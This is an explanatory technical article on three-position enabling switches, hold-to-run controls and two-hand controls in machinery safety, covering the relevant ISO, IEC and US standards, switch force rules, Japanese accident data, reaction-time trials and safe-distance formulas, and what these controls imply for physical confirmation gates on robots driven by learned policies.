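# Enabling switches, hold-to-run controls and two-hand controls as models for confirming robot actions

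## What the three controls do and why machinery uses them

An industrial robot normally works inside a cell, a fenced area with a gate, and a sensor on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it. To teach the arm a new path, however, a worker goes in with the gate open, stands near the arm, drives it to each point of the path and stores the point. The worker holds a teach pendant, a hand-held unit for moving and programming the robot, which has an enabling switch where the fingers close around it. The arm can move only while the worker keeps light pressure on that switch. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from a maker of these switches, lists equipment start-up and changeovers as other jobs that bring people this close to moving parts.

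Enabling switches, hold-to-run controls and two-hand controls allow hazardous motion only while a person keeps acting on them. This makes motion depend on a human hand, which is roughly what a designer wants from a physical confirmation for a robot that chooses its own movements. How closely the controls resemble such a confirmation is less obvious and depends on what each one does.

### Definitions

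An enabling device is a manual control that permits motion while a person holds it in one position. A separate control, usually a direction key on the pendant, starts the motion. *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, by Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, quotes the 2003 edition of ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, which defines an enabling device as an additional manual device that is used together with a start control and allows the machine to function while someone continuously operates the device. Robot pendants have a three-position enabling switch, which is off when released, on under light pressure and off again when squeezed hard, because a startled person may either let go or clench.

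A hold-to-run control starts motion and keeps it going only while somebody actuates it. The up-and-down switch of a mechanical car park commonly works this way, and the platform stops where it is when the operator releases the switch.

A two-hand control keeps the operator's hands away from the hazard by requiring both at once. The usual example is a press whose tool closes only while the operator presses two buttons set well apart. The remaining danger is after-reach, where the operator starts the stroke and then reaches in before the tool has stopped.

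A two-hand control monitors whether the operator presses both buttons at the same time, which not every control with two buttons does. Axelent, a manufacturer of machine guards, describes a hold-to-run arrangement in which an on-screen button works only while the operator also presses a separate enabling button. That arrangement needs the two inputs in sequence. The standard for two-hand controls, ISO 13851 (*Safety of machinery*, 2019), excludes enabling and hold-to-run devices from its scope, so a designer cannot simply apply its rules to an enabling device.

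These controls differ from three more familiar inputs. An ordinary start button starts a machine and has no further effect. With an emergency stop, the machine is free to run until a person reaches for the control and presses it. A one-time approval is a single press or click that releases an action, which then runs without further input.

| Control | What the input does | What happens if the person lets go or does nothing more | What the input is meant to establish |
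|---|---|---|---|
| Start button | Starts motion | Motion continues | Somebody wanted the machine to start |
| Emergency stop | Stops motion | Without a press, the machine keeps running | Somebody saw a reason to stop and reached the button |
| One-time approval | Releases an action | The action runs to its end | Somebody agreed before the action began |
| Enabling device | Permits motion that another control starts | Motion stops | Somebody is present and still permits motion |
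| Hold-to-run control | Starts and sustains motion | Motion stops | Somebody is present and wants this motion now |
| Two-hand control | Starts and sustains the dangerous part of the motion | Motion stops | Both of the operator's hands are on the control |

The third column matters most for safety. If the worker in the cell trips, faints or drops the pendant, an emergency stop is useless unless somebody else is near it, and a one-time approval given ten seconds earlier remains in force. A held control stops the machine without anyone deciding to stop it. However, it occupies a hand for the whole job and interrupts the work whenever the grip slips. This gives people a motive to defeat the control, which means deliberately making it ineffective. For example, they may tape the switch down, and it then establishes nothing listed in the last column.

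A two-hand control protects only the person using it. A colleague standing beside the press can still put a hand under the tool while the operator holds both buttons. Enabling devices have much the same limit, which the robot standards address with additional devices. Fukui and colleagues report that under the 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, when several people inside the fence each have an enabling device, the robot may move only while all of them hold their devices in the middle position. The 1999 American robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, gives the person teaching the robot sole control of its motion and requires anybody else in the restricted space to carry and use an enabling device too.

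### From the train cab to the teach pendant

Dead-man controls are older than robots. On steam trains, a fireman rode with the driver and could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and underground trains had no fireman, so in the early twentieth century operators began to fit a handle that the driver had to keep pressed down. If it sprang up, the power was cut and the brakes came on. These controls first became widespread on mass-produced one-man trams. Some locomotives later had a pedal that the driver had to keep in a middle position, neither released nor fully down, because a slumped body can hold an ordinary pedal to the floor. Garden machinery uses the same principle. Since 1982, every walk-behind mower sold in the United States has had a bar on the handle, and the blades must stop within three seconds of its release.

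A driver's handle and a robot pendant guard against different failures, though. The handle is mainly for a driver who can no longer act, and the people at risk are mostly the passengers. The person holding a pendant is usually awake, busy and within reach of the arm. The switch has to work when that person is frightened, which led to the squeeze-to-stop position on robots.

According to Fukui and colleagues, ANSI/RIA R15.06 made three-position switches compulsory on American robot pendants in 1999, ISO 10218-1 adopted the requirement in 2006, and a separate product standard for the switches, IEC 60947-5-8, followed that October. Fukui and colleagues work for IDEC and helped to start work on the product standard through a Japanese industry association. They had a commercial interest in the result, although the American requirement came seven years before the product standard.

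Requirements for machine tools have changed in the same direction. The revised ISO 16090-1 always requires an enabling device for manual intervention under restricted operating conditions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, which has prepared the standard for adoption in India. The earlier edition let manufacturers leave the device out.

### The rule for running with the guard open

Guards are the normal protection, and ISO 12100 treats work without them as a special mode. *Operation of enabling switches*, a product manual, reproduces the English wording of the 2003 rule. The rule applies when setting, teaching, process changeover, fault-finding, cleaning or maintenance requires someone to move or remove a guard or disable a protective device, and the machine must run during the work. If the worker can do the job with the machine stopped, the rule does not permit running it.

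DGUV's *Reduced speed for fluid power control systems* (2019), an information sheet from the German social accident insurers, sets out the conditions under the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 and the European Machinery Directive:

- all other control modes are off;
- the machine operates only under continuous actuation of an enabling device, a two-hand control or a hold-to-run control;
- it operates only under conditions of reduced risk, for example at reduced speed.

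The conditions depend on each other. If another mode stayed active, a production program or a second control panel could start a movement without the worker's knowledge. A held control works only if the person notices the danger and reacts, and the machine stops in time. Low speed provides part of that time. The machine's stopping time, which runs from the change of input to the end of hazardous motion, uses some of it.

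For the machines that DGUV discusses, such as presses, machine tools and plastics machinery, the maximum permitted reduced speed ranges from 10 millimetres per second to 2 metres per minute (about 33 millimetres per second), depending on the machine and the branch of industry. DGUV wrote in 2019 that, judging by the enquiries it received from companies, many machines still had no reduced speed for setting work.

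DGUV's *Industrial robots* describes two manual modes in which the safeguards may be open. In T1, used for setting and programming, the robot may travel at up to 250 millimetres per second, and the worker needs both an enabling switch and a hold-to-run control. The worker uses one hand to permit motion in general and the other to command a particular movement. In T2, used for testing a program at operating speed, the robot may run at up to full speed with the same two controls, but the worker must have a protected position, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot. So even when a trained worker is holding both controls, the guidance also requires either low speed or a protected position.

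The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current as of early October 2026, but it will probably be replaced soon. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of the new edition, moves the requirements for control systems to a new clause, so clause numbers in older guidance will no longer match. The public enquiry on a third draft ended on 14 September, according to the German standards body's entry, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). Certifico, an Italian compliance site, lists international voting as closing the next day. The new EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to the testing and certification company Intertek (2025), and Certifico warns that a matching edition of the general standard may not be available by then. Anyone designing to the open-guard rule should check its wording again once the new edition appears.

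### Deaths close to moving parts

Japan has a comparable rule. Workers must in principle stop a machine before they adjust it, and the government told employers in a 2013 circular to use an enabling device or a hold-to-run control when the machine has to keep running. In *製造現場におけるIoTを活用した安全管理システムに関する研究*, a 2020 report to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on safety management in factories, Umezaki (梅崎), Shimizu (清水) and colleagues give some evidence on how much this kind of work matters.

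The researchers examined two sets of fatal accidents in which a manufacturing machine had caught or struck the victim, excluding construction machines and vehicles such as forklifts. For each death they asked "why?" repeatedly, working back from the immediate cause, and recorded whether it involved work close to a moving part that nobody had stopped. Such work was involved in 57 of 129 deaths between 1989 and 2002 (44 per cent) and in 85 of 109 between 2014 and 2018 (78 per cent). A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (chi-squared test).

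The test does not identify the cause of the difference. The earlier sample covers Tokyo and three neighbouring prefectures, while the later one covers eleven prefectures, including Osaka and Aichi, the centre of the Japanese car industry. A different mix of factories could therefore account for some of the change. Close work makes up a larger share of the deaths in the later sample, but the figures do not show that it has become more deadly in absolute terms, because the samples cover periods of different lengths as well as different areas.

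Umezaki and colleagues suggest that the share rose because, over thirty years, firms scrapped many dangerous old machines and put guards on those that were easy to guard, which left the jobs that guards do not suit. They say this is a judgement from experience with the accident files and that they cannot quantify the causes. The explanation seems plausible, but their main remedy is to design such jobs out of existence, whereas held controls are for the jobs that remain.

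### Permission and the direction of errors

Behind all these rules is a simple piece of logic. Umezaki and colleagues write it with variables that can only be 1 or 0. With slightly simplified letters:

W(t) = I(t) AND C(t)

Here I is 1 when there is a command to run, C is 1 when a protective device confirms that people are safe, and W is 1 when the machine has permission to move. If either I or C is 0 at time t, the machine stops. On the pendant, the direction key supplies I and the enabling switch supplies C.

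No device is free of faults, so the designer has to choose which way it fails. Let S be the true state of affairs, 1 if people really are safe and 0 if they are not. The requirement is then

S(t) ≥ C(t)

at every moment. The inequality allows C to be 0 while S is 1: the machine stops for no good reason, and production suffers. It rules out C being 1 while S is 0, because the machine would then run with somebody in danger. Errors may occur only towards stopping.

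A light sensor can check a danger zone for people in two ways. One is to send out light and watch for a reflection from a body. If the lamp fails, there is no reflection and the zone appears empty. The other is to send a beam across the zone and permit motion only while the light reaches the far side. The machine then stops if the lamp fails, a cable is cut or a person blocks the beam. Umezaki and colleagues call the first arrangement danger-detecting and the second safety-confirming, and they accept only the second for an interlock. An enabling switch follows the second pattern because permission depends on a signal that is present only while the contacts are closed, so a broken wire removes permission just as releasing the switch does.

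The AND belongs in the safety controller, the separate, high-reliability part of the control system that can stop the machine whatever the main program commands. An enabling switch takes over when the gate interlock is out of action, so IDEC argues that the system around the switch must be as dependable as that interlock. For industrial robots this normally means performance level d on the ISO 13849-1 scale, which runs from a to e and grades how reliable a safety function has to be.

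The scheme has a gap when a person supplies the confirmation. Good circuits can ensure that C drops to 0 when the hand opens, but not that the hand opens when S drops to 0. Umezaki and colleagues observe that an enabling switch uses the person as a sensor, and that tiredness makes this sensor worse. In the same report, they accept that dangerous errors are unavoidable wherever people have to recognise, judge and avoid a hazard. An enabling switch therefore combines a fail-safe circuit with a human judgement that can fail in a safe or a dangerous direction. This is a good reason for the open-guard rule to require low speed as well.

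### When the robot chooses the motion

A confirmation gate is a point where a robot must wait for a person's physical input before continuing. The input can be a one-time approval or a held confirmation, which the person must maintain for as long as the action lasts. All three machinery controls require held confirmation.

These controls, however, were developed for machines whose motion someone had chosen beforehand. A worker teaching a path presses a key for one direction, expects the arm to move that way, and can recognise any other movement as a fault. A robot may instead run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data into robot motion without a fixed program. The run command I then comes from the model, and the person supplies only C. The AND works as before, regardless of where the command came from, but the person now has to judge a movement they did not ask for and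 may not know in advance.

This is partly an old problem. Umezaki and colleagues note that automated production lines move in response to programs and outside signals, so a worker cannot predict a machine's next move by paying attention. With a learned policy, there may also be no written sequence to consult. ISO's 2025 draft adds a reference to the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence in its clause on identifying hazards.

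The designer of a confirmation gate can carry over the fail-safe circuit and the measured stopping time from machinery practice, because neither depends on whether the person or the robot chooses the motion. The value of the person's grip might change when the robot chooses.

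## Making a switch that stops the machine when a startled hand lets go or squeezes

A three-position enabling switch is meant to stop the robot whether a startled worker lets go or clenches. Anyone can check the mechanism on paper, but most of the published ergonomics research comes from IDEC. The company's claims about how people behave need more caution because they also promote its products.

### The switch state by state

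Position 1 is the released switch, position 2 is the light press in the middle, and position 3 is the hard squeeze. Fukui and colleagues describe four movements between them:

| Movement of the hand | Contacts | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Light press, from 1 to 2 | Close | A separate control can now start motion |
| Letting go, from 2 to 1 | Open | Motion stops |
| Hard squeeze, from 2 to 3 | Open | Motion stops |
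| Relaxing after a hard squeeze, from 3 back to 1 | Stay open | The robot stays stopped |

When a worker relaxes a hard squeeze, the button passes through its middle position again. If the contacts closed there, a worker who had just stopped the robot by clenching would re-enable it by loosening the grip, possibly while still in its path. IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore does not allow the enabling function to come on as the button returns from position 3 (fully squeezed) to position 2 (the middle). The worker has to let go completely and press lightly again.

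Permission therefore depends on the button's recent past as well as its current position. C, the signal defined earlier as confirming that people are safe, is 1 only while the button is in the middle position and has not been in position 3 since its last full release. A three-position switch does this mechanically, by keeping the contacts open for the whole return stroke. Someone who builds a similar control from a force sensor and software has to program it. A rule that permits motion whenever the grip force is between, say, 3 and 15 newtons might pass a quick test but restart the robot when a frightened hand relaxes its squeeze.

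The worker's other hand may still be holding down the direction key when the enabling hand presses lightly again. A controller that accepts the old key press as a current command would then move the arm at once. Requiring a new key press after every loss of permission is safer.

### A two-position switch and a clenched hand

An ordinary two-position switch is on when pressed and off when released. In *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues compare it with a three-position switch in one scenario. A worker is operating a robot normally when something goes wrong, perhaps a mistaken input, and the robot endangers the worker.

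Suppose the worker is guiding a gripper towards a fixture and presses the wrong direction key, so that the arm swings towards their head. Both kinds of switch stop the arm if the worker's hand flies open, but only the three-position switch stops it if the hand clenches, because squeezing a two-position switch keeps its contacts closed. The direction key may not help either, because a person who clenches one hand may well clench the other and keep the key down. If a fault is driving the arm, releasing the key may not stop it.

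The third position helps only if a clenching hand presses the switch harder. Miyauchi and colleagues compare two hand-held grips, one with a thumb button and one that the whole hand squeezes. They prefer the whole-hand grip because a thumb tires sooner over a long job and because the force of a startled grip goes straight into the switch. With a thumb button, the fingers could close hard around the handle while the thumb stayed where it was. A confirmation button on a desk or wall is even weaker in this respect, since clenching a fist in alarm does not press it any harder.

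The contacts also have to open when the worker squeezes hard or lets go. In the switch that IDEC developed in 1997, a squeeze into position 3 has direct opening action, meaning that the force of the hand pushes the contacts apart without relying on a spring. This matters if the contacts have stuck together. When the worker lets go, the hand supplies no force and the switch has to open by itself. A second contact reduces the risk that one stuck contact keeps the robot enabled, and the IDEC range that Fukui and colleagues describe includes both two-contact switches and single-contact switches for use in pairs.

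### The force rules of IEC 60947-5-8

Until 2006 the standards required three switch positions but did not specify how hard a person should have to press. According to Fukui and colleagues, pendant makers set the forces by trial and error for each new model. IEC 60947-5-8, a product standard that IDEC promoted, then set limits on these forces. The Japanese Standards Association supported the work for three years, and national experts at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) agreed unanimously that a standard was needed.

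Let F1 be the force needed to press the switch into the middle position, F2 the force needed to hold it there, and F3 the force needed to push it past the middle into the off position. Fukui and colleagues give these rules from the 2006 edition:

F2 ≤ 10 N

F3 ≥ 2 × F2

F3 ≥ 2 × F1

Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The limit on F2 is for workers who have to hold the switch for hours. The two rules on F3 make squeezing the switch distinct from holding it, so that a worker concentrating on the job doesn't accidentally squeeze it into position 3.

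All the values quoted for F3 are minimums. A switch that took 10 newtons to hold and 200 to squeeze off would satisfy these three rules, and many people would fail to stop a robot with it. The rules protect against fatigue and interruptions to work, but whether a worker can stop the robot by squeezing in a panic depends on the manufacturer choosing a sensible upper limit.

A second edition replaced the 2006 text in 2020. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020) describes it as a technical revision, prompted in part by the growing range of uses for these switches. The contents list in IEC's *Control circuit devices and switching elements* (2020) still includes a graph of operating force, travel and contact status, so the standard still covers force. However, the 10-newton limit and the factor of two are 2006 values, and a designer should check them in the current edition before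 relying on them. The contents list also includes a mandatory annex on how to determine reliability data for switches in safety functions, which a designer needs to calculate a performance level.

In Fukui and colleagues' translation of the 2006 edition, a switch that nobody is operating must cause a stop command or prevent the machine from starting. In IEC's summary of the 2020 edition, the signal must start a stop function and also prevent the machine from starting, though the difference could come from the translation. Requiring both is better for a confirmation gate, because a robot that only had to stop when the person let go could then start again by itself.

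### Fatigue, unwanted stops and the panic stop

Real switches take much less force to hold than the 2006 limit allows. Miyauchi and colleagues give forces for two IDEC switches. In the slow-action model, the contacts move in step with the button. In the snap-action model, they jump at a certain point, and the finger feels a click. Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, also give forces for three complete grips from the same company, which a worker holds in one hand.

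| Switch or grip | Force to hold the middle position | Force to pass beyond it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-action switch (1997) | about 3 N | about 15 N | 5 |
| Snap-action switch | about 3 N | about 25 N | 8 |
| HE1G grip | about 12 N | about 46 N | 4 |
| HE1G-L grip, same shape with lighter action | about 4 N | about 30 N | 7.5 |
| HE2G grip, smaller | about 3 N | about 27 N | 9 |

The HE1G needs more than 10 newtons to hold, but this does not necessarily break the 2006 rule. That edition covers only the switch component, not the finished enabling device, where a lever or a rubber cover can add to the force.

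All five have a ratio well above two because of the nature of the work. Miyauchi and colleagues point out that teaching a robot can take a whole day. As workers concentrate on the robot's path, their grip slackens or tightens without their noticing. If it slackens too far, the switch drops to position 1. In both of the switches that Miyauchi and colleagues describe, the button can come back about a millimetre before the contacts open, which allows for some slackening. If the grip tightens too far, the switch goes into position 3. Either way, the robot stops unnecessarily, and the worker has to restart the movement and is more tempted to tape the switch down.

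A low holding force reduces fatigue, but it also makes the switch easier to squeeze off by accident unless F3 stays high, and a high F3 makes the panic stop harder to trigger. The worst outcome for the worker is a clench just short of F3, because the switch stays on even though the worker has reacted and probably believes that the robot will stop.

People's hands vary enough in size and strength that using one switch setting for everyone is awkward. Kamatani and colleagues cite Japanese statistics in which hand length varies by 35 to 40 millimetres within each sex, and women's hands are on average about 10 millimetres shorter than men's. Women's grip strength is on average about 17 kilograms lower. Among men, grip strength peaks at ages 35 to 39 and is about 5.5 to 6.5 kilograms lower at 18 and at 60.

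Even the smallest of these differences, 5.5 kilograms or about 54 newtons, is larger than the force needed to squeeze off the stiffest grip in the table. Most healthy adults could therefore squeeze off any of the five if they used their full strength. But a person who tightens their hand in fright, perhaps with an awkward hold on a heavy pendant, may use far less. None of the three IDEC papers reports how hard startled people squeeze, which a designer would need to know to set an upper limit for F3.

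Kamatani and colleagues asked 42 people of mixed age and sex to rank the three grips on how easy they were to hold, how easy it was to stay in the middle position, and how suitable the force was for squeezing past it. For the squeeze, people with longer hands tended to favour the stiff HE1G, people with medium hands the HE1G-L, and people with short hands the small HE2G. The overall recommendation follows the same order, although the differences are slight for the longest and shortest hands.

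For staying in the middle position, the HE1G-L became more popular as hand length increased, but its popularity fell among people with hands longer than 190 millimetres, some of whom chose the smaller HE2G. Kamatani and colleagues guess that people with large hands are often strong and were afraid of squeezing a comfortable, light grip too far. This is plausible and fits the general argument for a wide gap between the forces. However, the survey measured only which grip people like, not how they react when startled, and all three products came from the company that ran it.

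For a long job, changing hands may help more than adjusting the spring. Fukui and colleagues show small pendants that a worker can hold in either hand, and larger ones with a switch on each side. But a second switch on the same pendant complicates the logic.

### What the robot standards require

In addition to the three-position action and the rule for several people inside the fence, the 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 set these conditions for the enabling device, as Fukui and colleagues reproduce them:

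- The device works independently of every other motion control, whether it sits in the pendant or in a separate grip.
- If one device has two or more switches, squeezing any of them fully stops the robot and overrides the others.
- Dropping the device must not cause a fault that lets the robot move.
- If the safety system loses power, any enabling output must signal a stop.

Independence keeps a fault in the motion controls from reaching the enabling circuit, but a designer can still put both controls in one handle. Kamatani and colleagues describe optional additions to the HE2G, including a spring-return button that drives the machine only while the worker presses it. The button acts as a hold-to-run control and the grip around it as the enabling device. Other options are a key switch that limits who can use the grip, a lamp that shows when the grip is live, and an emergency stop button.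 They distinguish the emergency stop from the grip because a person presses the stop after recognising a danger, whereas the grip also responds to an involuntary movement.

Two switches on one pendant need different logic from two people with a device each. The purpose of the second switch is to let the worker change hands without stopping the robot, so one hand in the middle position has to be enough. With L and R for the positions of the left and right switches, the rule amounts to

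C = (L = 2 OR R = 2) AND L ≠ 3 AND R ≠ 3

For n people, each with a separate device, every signal has to be present:

C = C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND Cₙ

The two-switch rule is difficult to apply with basic three-position switches, because they are off in both position 1 and position 3 and the controller cannot distinguish a resting hand from a panic squeeze. If the right hand is holding its switch in the middle position, clenching the left hand would have no effect. Fukui and colleagues describe switches with an additional monitoring contact that distinguishes the two positions, so the controller can give the squeeze priority.

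The stop also has to continue after the squeeze ends. When the left hand relaxes, L returns to 1 while R is still 2, and the formula on its own would give permission back. ISO 10218-1 calls for a protective stop here, and the controller should keep it in force until the worker deliberately starts again. Even then, if a worker has both switches in the middle position and lets go of only one in alarm, the robot keeps its permission, because the logic treats this as an ordinary change of hands.

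Not all rules are this detailed. Umezaki and colleagues note that Japan's 2013 circular does not specify any characteristics for enabling or hold-to-run devices.

The robot standard has changed since 2006. The third edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, appeared in February 2025 and replaced the 2011 edition. It keeps a clause on enabling (5.5.4) and makes the 2020 edition of IEC 60947-5-8 one of its binding references, so the three-position switch is still part of the scheme. The 2006 text covered the enabling device in its requirements for the pendant. The new edition lists an "enabling function" among the safety functions, alongside the restart interlock and the limits on stopping time. This suits a designer whose confirmation device is not a pendant, because it emphasizes what the function has to do.

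The foreword to the 2025 edition lists the main changes as new requirements for operating modes, functional safety, robot classes, cybersecurity and collaborative work, and does not mention enabling devices. This suggests that the 2006 conditions are substantially unchanged, but a list of main changes would leave out smaller ones, so anyone certifying a product has to compare the wording of clause 5.5.4.

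ISO 10218-1 applies to working adults in workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover consumer robots or service robots in places open to the public. The designer of a household robot can borrow the three-position switch for a confirmation gate, but the standard is no assurance that the switch will suit a child, a visitor or somebody with arthritis.

### Where the claim about startled people comes from

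According to a note to the enabling-device clause of the American robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, tests have shown that people in an emergency either let go or grip hard. Miyauchi and colleagues quote the note and report that the standard enforced the clause's requirement from June 2001. The note leaves out who ran the tests, how many people took part and what kind of emergency was used.

Miyauchi and colleagues add that the Japanese labour ministry's industrial safety institute had checked the point, but they give no figures for those checks either and refer the reader to two earlier papers by IDEC staff. Fukui and colleagues quote the American note again in 2007. Kamatani and colleagues repeat the scenario of the worker who clenches, also without new tests on startled people. IDEC later recommended the switch for a wider use. *人‐ロボット協調安全を実現するための考え方およびキーデバイスとしての3ポジションイネーブルスイッチ*, by Nobuhiro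 (延廣), Dohi (土肥) and colleagues (2018), proposed it as a key device for people who work beside a running robot with no fence between them.

So a standard and several company papers have repeated a sentence about unnamed tests without adding to the original evidence. The sentence may still be true. If even some startled people squeeze, a two-position switch will fail some of its users, and the third position is worth having. But unless startled people always squeeze or let go, a three-position switch has a gap too, because a person who freezes with an unchanged grip leaves the robot enabled.

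### The Nagaoka experiment

Umezaki and colleagues report an independent test from their factory-safety project. Co-author 芳司 works at Nagaoka University of Technology. The project's publication list, *研究成果の刊行に関する一覧表*, records the enabling-switch work as two conference posters that 茶本 and 芳司 presented in 2019. An ethics committee reviewed the experiments in advance.

In a first trial, eight people played a puzzle game on a monitor, and four of them also held a three-position enabling switch. Everyone had a goniometer, which measures joint angle, taped to the index finger of the hand that was not playing. In one run, the participants knew they had to operate the switch after 20 seconds and could watch a countdown on the screen. In the other, the screen turned blue after 20 seconds without warning. The researchers timed the switch for the group that held one. For the other group, they timed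 how long the finger took to reach half of its largest movement after the event.

The participants reacted faster with the countdown than with the blue screen, and apart from outliers the pattern was the same with or without a switch. This is unsurprising, because a countdown lets people prepare. The blue screen is also a poor substitute for an approaching robot arm, because it may surprise people but gives them no reason to protect themselves.

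In the second trial, which was closer to the real situation, eleven people who had learned to use the enabling switch watched a robot arm moving on a screen. In one condition, a warning lamp came on at an unpredictable moment, and they had to operate the switch when they saw it. In the other, the screen suddenly showed the arm crashing towards them. Five people started with the lamp and six with the collision, so that practice would not favour either condition.

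They responded faster to the lamp, where they knew what would happen and only the timing was uncertain. Reaction times varied widely from person to person, and the slowest participant took 1.663 seconds to operate the switch after the accident. Some people let go when the accident happened, but more squeezed.

Umezaki and colleagues conclude that the switch needs its third position. Their trial reasonably supports this, because even a few people squeezing shows that a two-position switch would have left some robots running. The researchers also do not sell switches. It is uncertain how common squeezing is, since a majority of eleven people could be as few as six. The participants had just learned that either movement would stop the arm, so some of the squeezes may have been deliberate. The trial does not settle whether people sometimes freeze in front of a real machine, because everyone sat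 safely at a monitor with the task of watching for trouble.

Umezaki and colleagues call both trials preliminary and say the samples are too small for statistical significance. They still draw a practical lesson from the reaction times. Teaching and adjustment are fairly routine, so an employer can predict where and when a worker will be close to a hazard, and a worker who knows this in advance should react sooner.

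That advice is harder to follow when a learned policy chooses the robot's movements. The person holding the switch may not know when a dangerous movement will come or what it will look like. This resembles the collision condition more than the lamp condition. At 250 millimetres per second, the speed limit for manual work with the guard open, an arm would travel about 42 centimetres during the slowest participant's reaction, before it began to brake.

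## Setting up two-hand controls and their distance from the hazard

An enabling switch protects its holder from a moving robot only if the holder reacts. A two-hand control on a press does not rely on a reaction, because operators have to take a hand off a button before they can reach under the tool. They are safe if the tool has stopped by the time the hand arrives, which depends on the control logic and on how far the buttons are from the tool.

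### The functions in ISO 13851

ISO 13851 requires every two-hand control to make the operator use both hands at once, one on each button. The output signal, which lets the machine move, must last only while both buttons are held down. The design must also make accidental operation unlikely and the control difficult to defeat.

Two further functions, re-initiation and synchronous actuation, depend on the type of control. Re-initiation means that after the output has ended, the operator must release both buttons before it can begin again. Synchronous actuation means that the operator must press both buttons within 0.5 seconds of each other. ISO distinguishes this from simultaneous actuation, which only requires both buttons to be down during the same period, however long the operator waits between pressing one and pressing the other.

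Let L and R be 1 while the left and right buttons are down, and let t_L and t_R be the moments when the operator pressed them. A control with all the functions then follows two rules:

Output starts when L = R = 1, |t_L − t_R| ≤ 0.5 s, and both buttons have been up since the last attempt.

Output ends when L = 0 or R = 0.

| Requirement | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
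| Output only while both buttons are down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing either button ends the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against accidental operation and defeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both buttons released before a restart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both buttons pressed within 0.5 s | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum performance level | c | d | c, d or e (subclasses A, B and C) |

If the left button sticks down during a stroke, a Type I control lets the right button alone start every later stroke, leaving the operator's left hand free to go under the tool. Types II and III will not start another stroke until the left button comes up. Type III also prevents a start if one button was already down before the stroke, perhaps because the operator is leaning on it. In that situation, a Type II control would start the press as soon as the operator pressed the other button.

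A higher type number does not always mean more reliable electronics. A Type IIIA control has every function in the table, but its manufacturer may build it to performance level c, one level below a Type II control. The designer chooses the type through a risk assessment or takes it from the standard for that kind of machine, because ISO 13851 does not assign types to machines. ISO warns anyone considering Type I to check carefully that the two missing functions are unnecessary.

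The American rules use the word "concurrent" but give no figure. When a company asked about a press in continuous operation, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration replied by letter that the word allows only a small fraction of a second between pressing one control and pressing the other (OSHA, 1992). An engineer designing for both markets may therefore want a window shorter than half a second.

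### Holding the buttons or only tripping the stroke

ISO defines a two-hand control as one that has to maintain the hazardous motion as well as start it. American rules also allow a two-hand trip, which only starts the motion. According to OSHA (1975), a two-hand control must stop the slide, the moving part that carries the upper tool, if the operator lets go of a button, whereas a trip lets the slide complete its cycle.

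Both exist because mechanical presses use two kinds of clutch. A press keeps a heavy flywheel turning, and the clutch connects it to the slide for each stroke. A part-revolution clutch can disengage partway through the stroke, so that a brake can stop the slide. A full-revolution clutch stays engaged until the crankshaft has completed a full turn, even if the operator lets go of the buttons.

A two-hand trip is a one-time approval that requires both hands. It protects the operator only because the buttons are far enough from the tool that the dangerous part of the stroke ends before a hand can reach it. This can work for a press that closes in under a second. If a robot took a minute to clear a table after someone pressed both buttons, that person would have time to walk up to it while it was still moving.

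### Deriving the distance

Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, set out the reasoning behind the usual formula. The operator is safe if the hand takes longer to reach the tool than the machine takes to become harmless:

T_hand > T_machine

If the hand travels a distance D at an average speed S, then T_hand = D / S. Substituting this gives

D / S > T_machine

D > S × T_machine

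For a held control, T_machine is the stopping time. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds and a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second, the buttons must be more than 0.32 metres from the hazard. At 2.5 metres per second, that distance rises to 0.50 metres. Any allowance is added to these distances.

The stopping time includes the response times of the buttons, the safety controller and the valves, as well as the braking time. A designer who measures only from the moment the brake engages will put the buttons too close to the hazard.

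#### The American formulas

The US government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, gives the rule for a two-hand control in inches:

D_s > 63 inches per second × T_s

Sixty-three inches is 1.6 metres. The employer measures the stopping time T_s with the crankshaft at about 90 degrees, roughly halfway through the downstroke. For a trip, the time that matters is how long the press takes to close after the operator has pressed the buttons:

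D_m > 63 inches per second × T_m

T_m = (½ + 1/N) × time for one revolution

Here N is the number of points in each revolution at which the clutch can engage. The press may turn up to 1/N of a revolution before the clutch catches, and then needs another half turn to close the tool. At 120 revolutions a minute, one revolution takes 0.5 seconds. With a single engaging point, T_m is 0.75 seconds and the buttons must be more than 1.20 metres away. With four points, T_m falls to 0.375 seconds and the distance to 0.60 metres. The clutch with one engaging point needs more distance because the operator has more time to reach in before it catches.

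#### The international formula

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, has a general formula that Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, reproduces:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is now the distance in millimetres, and K is the approach speed, which is 2000 millimetres per second for hands and arms. If that speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with a K of 1600, but may not reduce the distance below 500. The distance is never less than 100 millimetres. T is the response time of the whole system. The designer either measures T and uses the highest of ten readings, or calculates it by adding the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Z allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and a brake that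 weakens with age.

D_DS is the distance a hand can move towards the hazard before the safeguard responds. On a two-hand control, an operator may be able to stretch their fingers forward while still pressing the button with the heel of the hand, unless a shroud around the button prevents it. ISO therefore has separate clauses for devices that prevent this encroachment and devices that do not. Pilz notes that the 2024 edition changed the two-hand formula, so a designer should take the exact allowance from clause 10 of the standard rather than an older guide.

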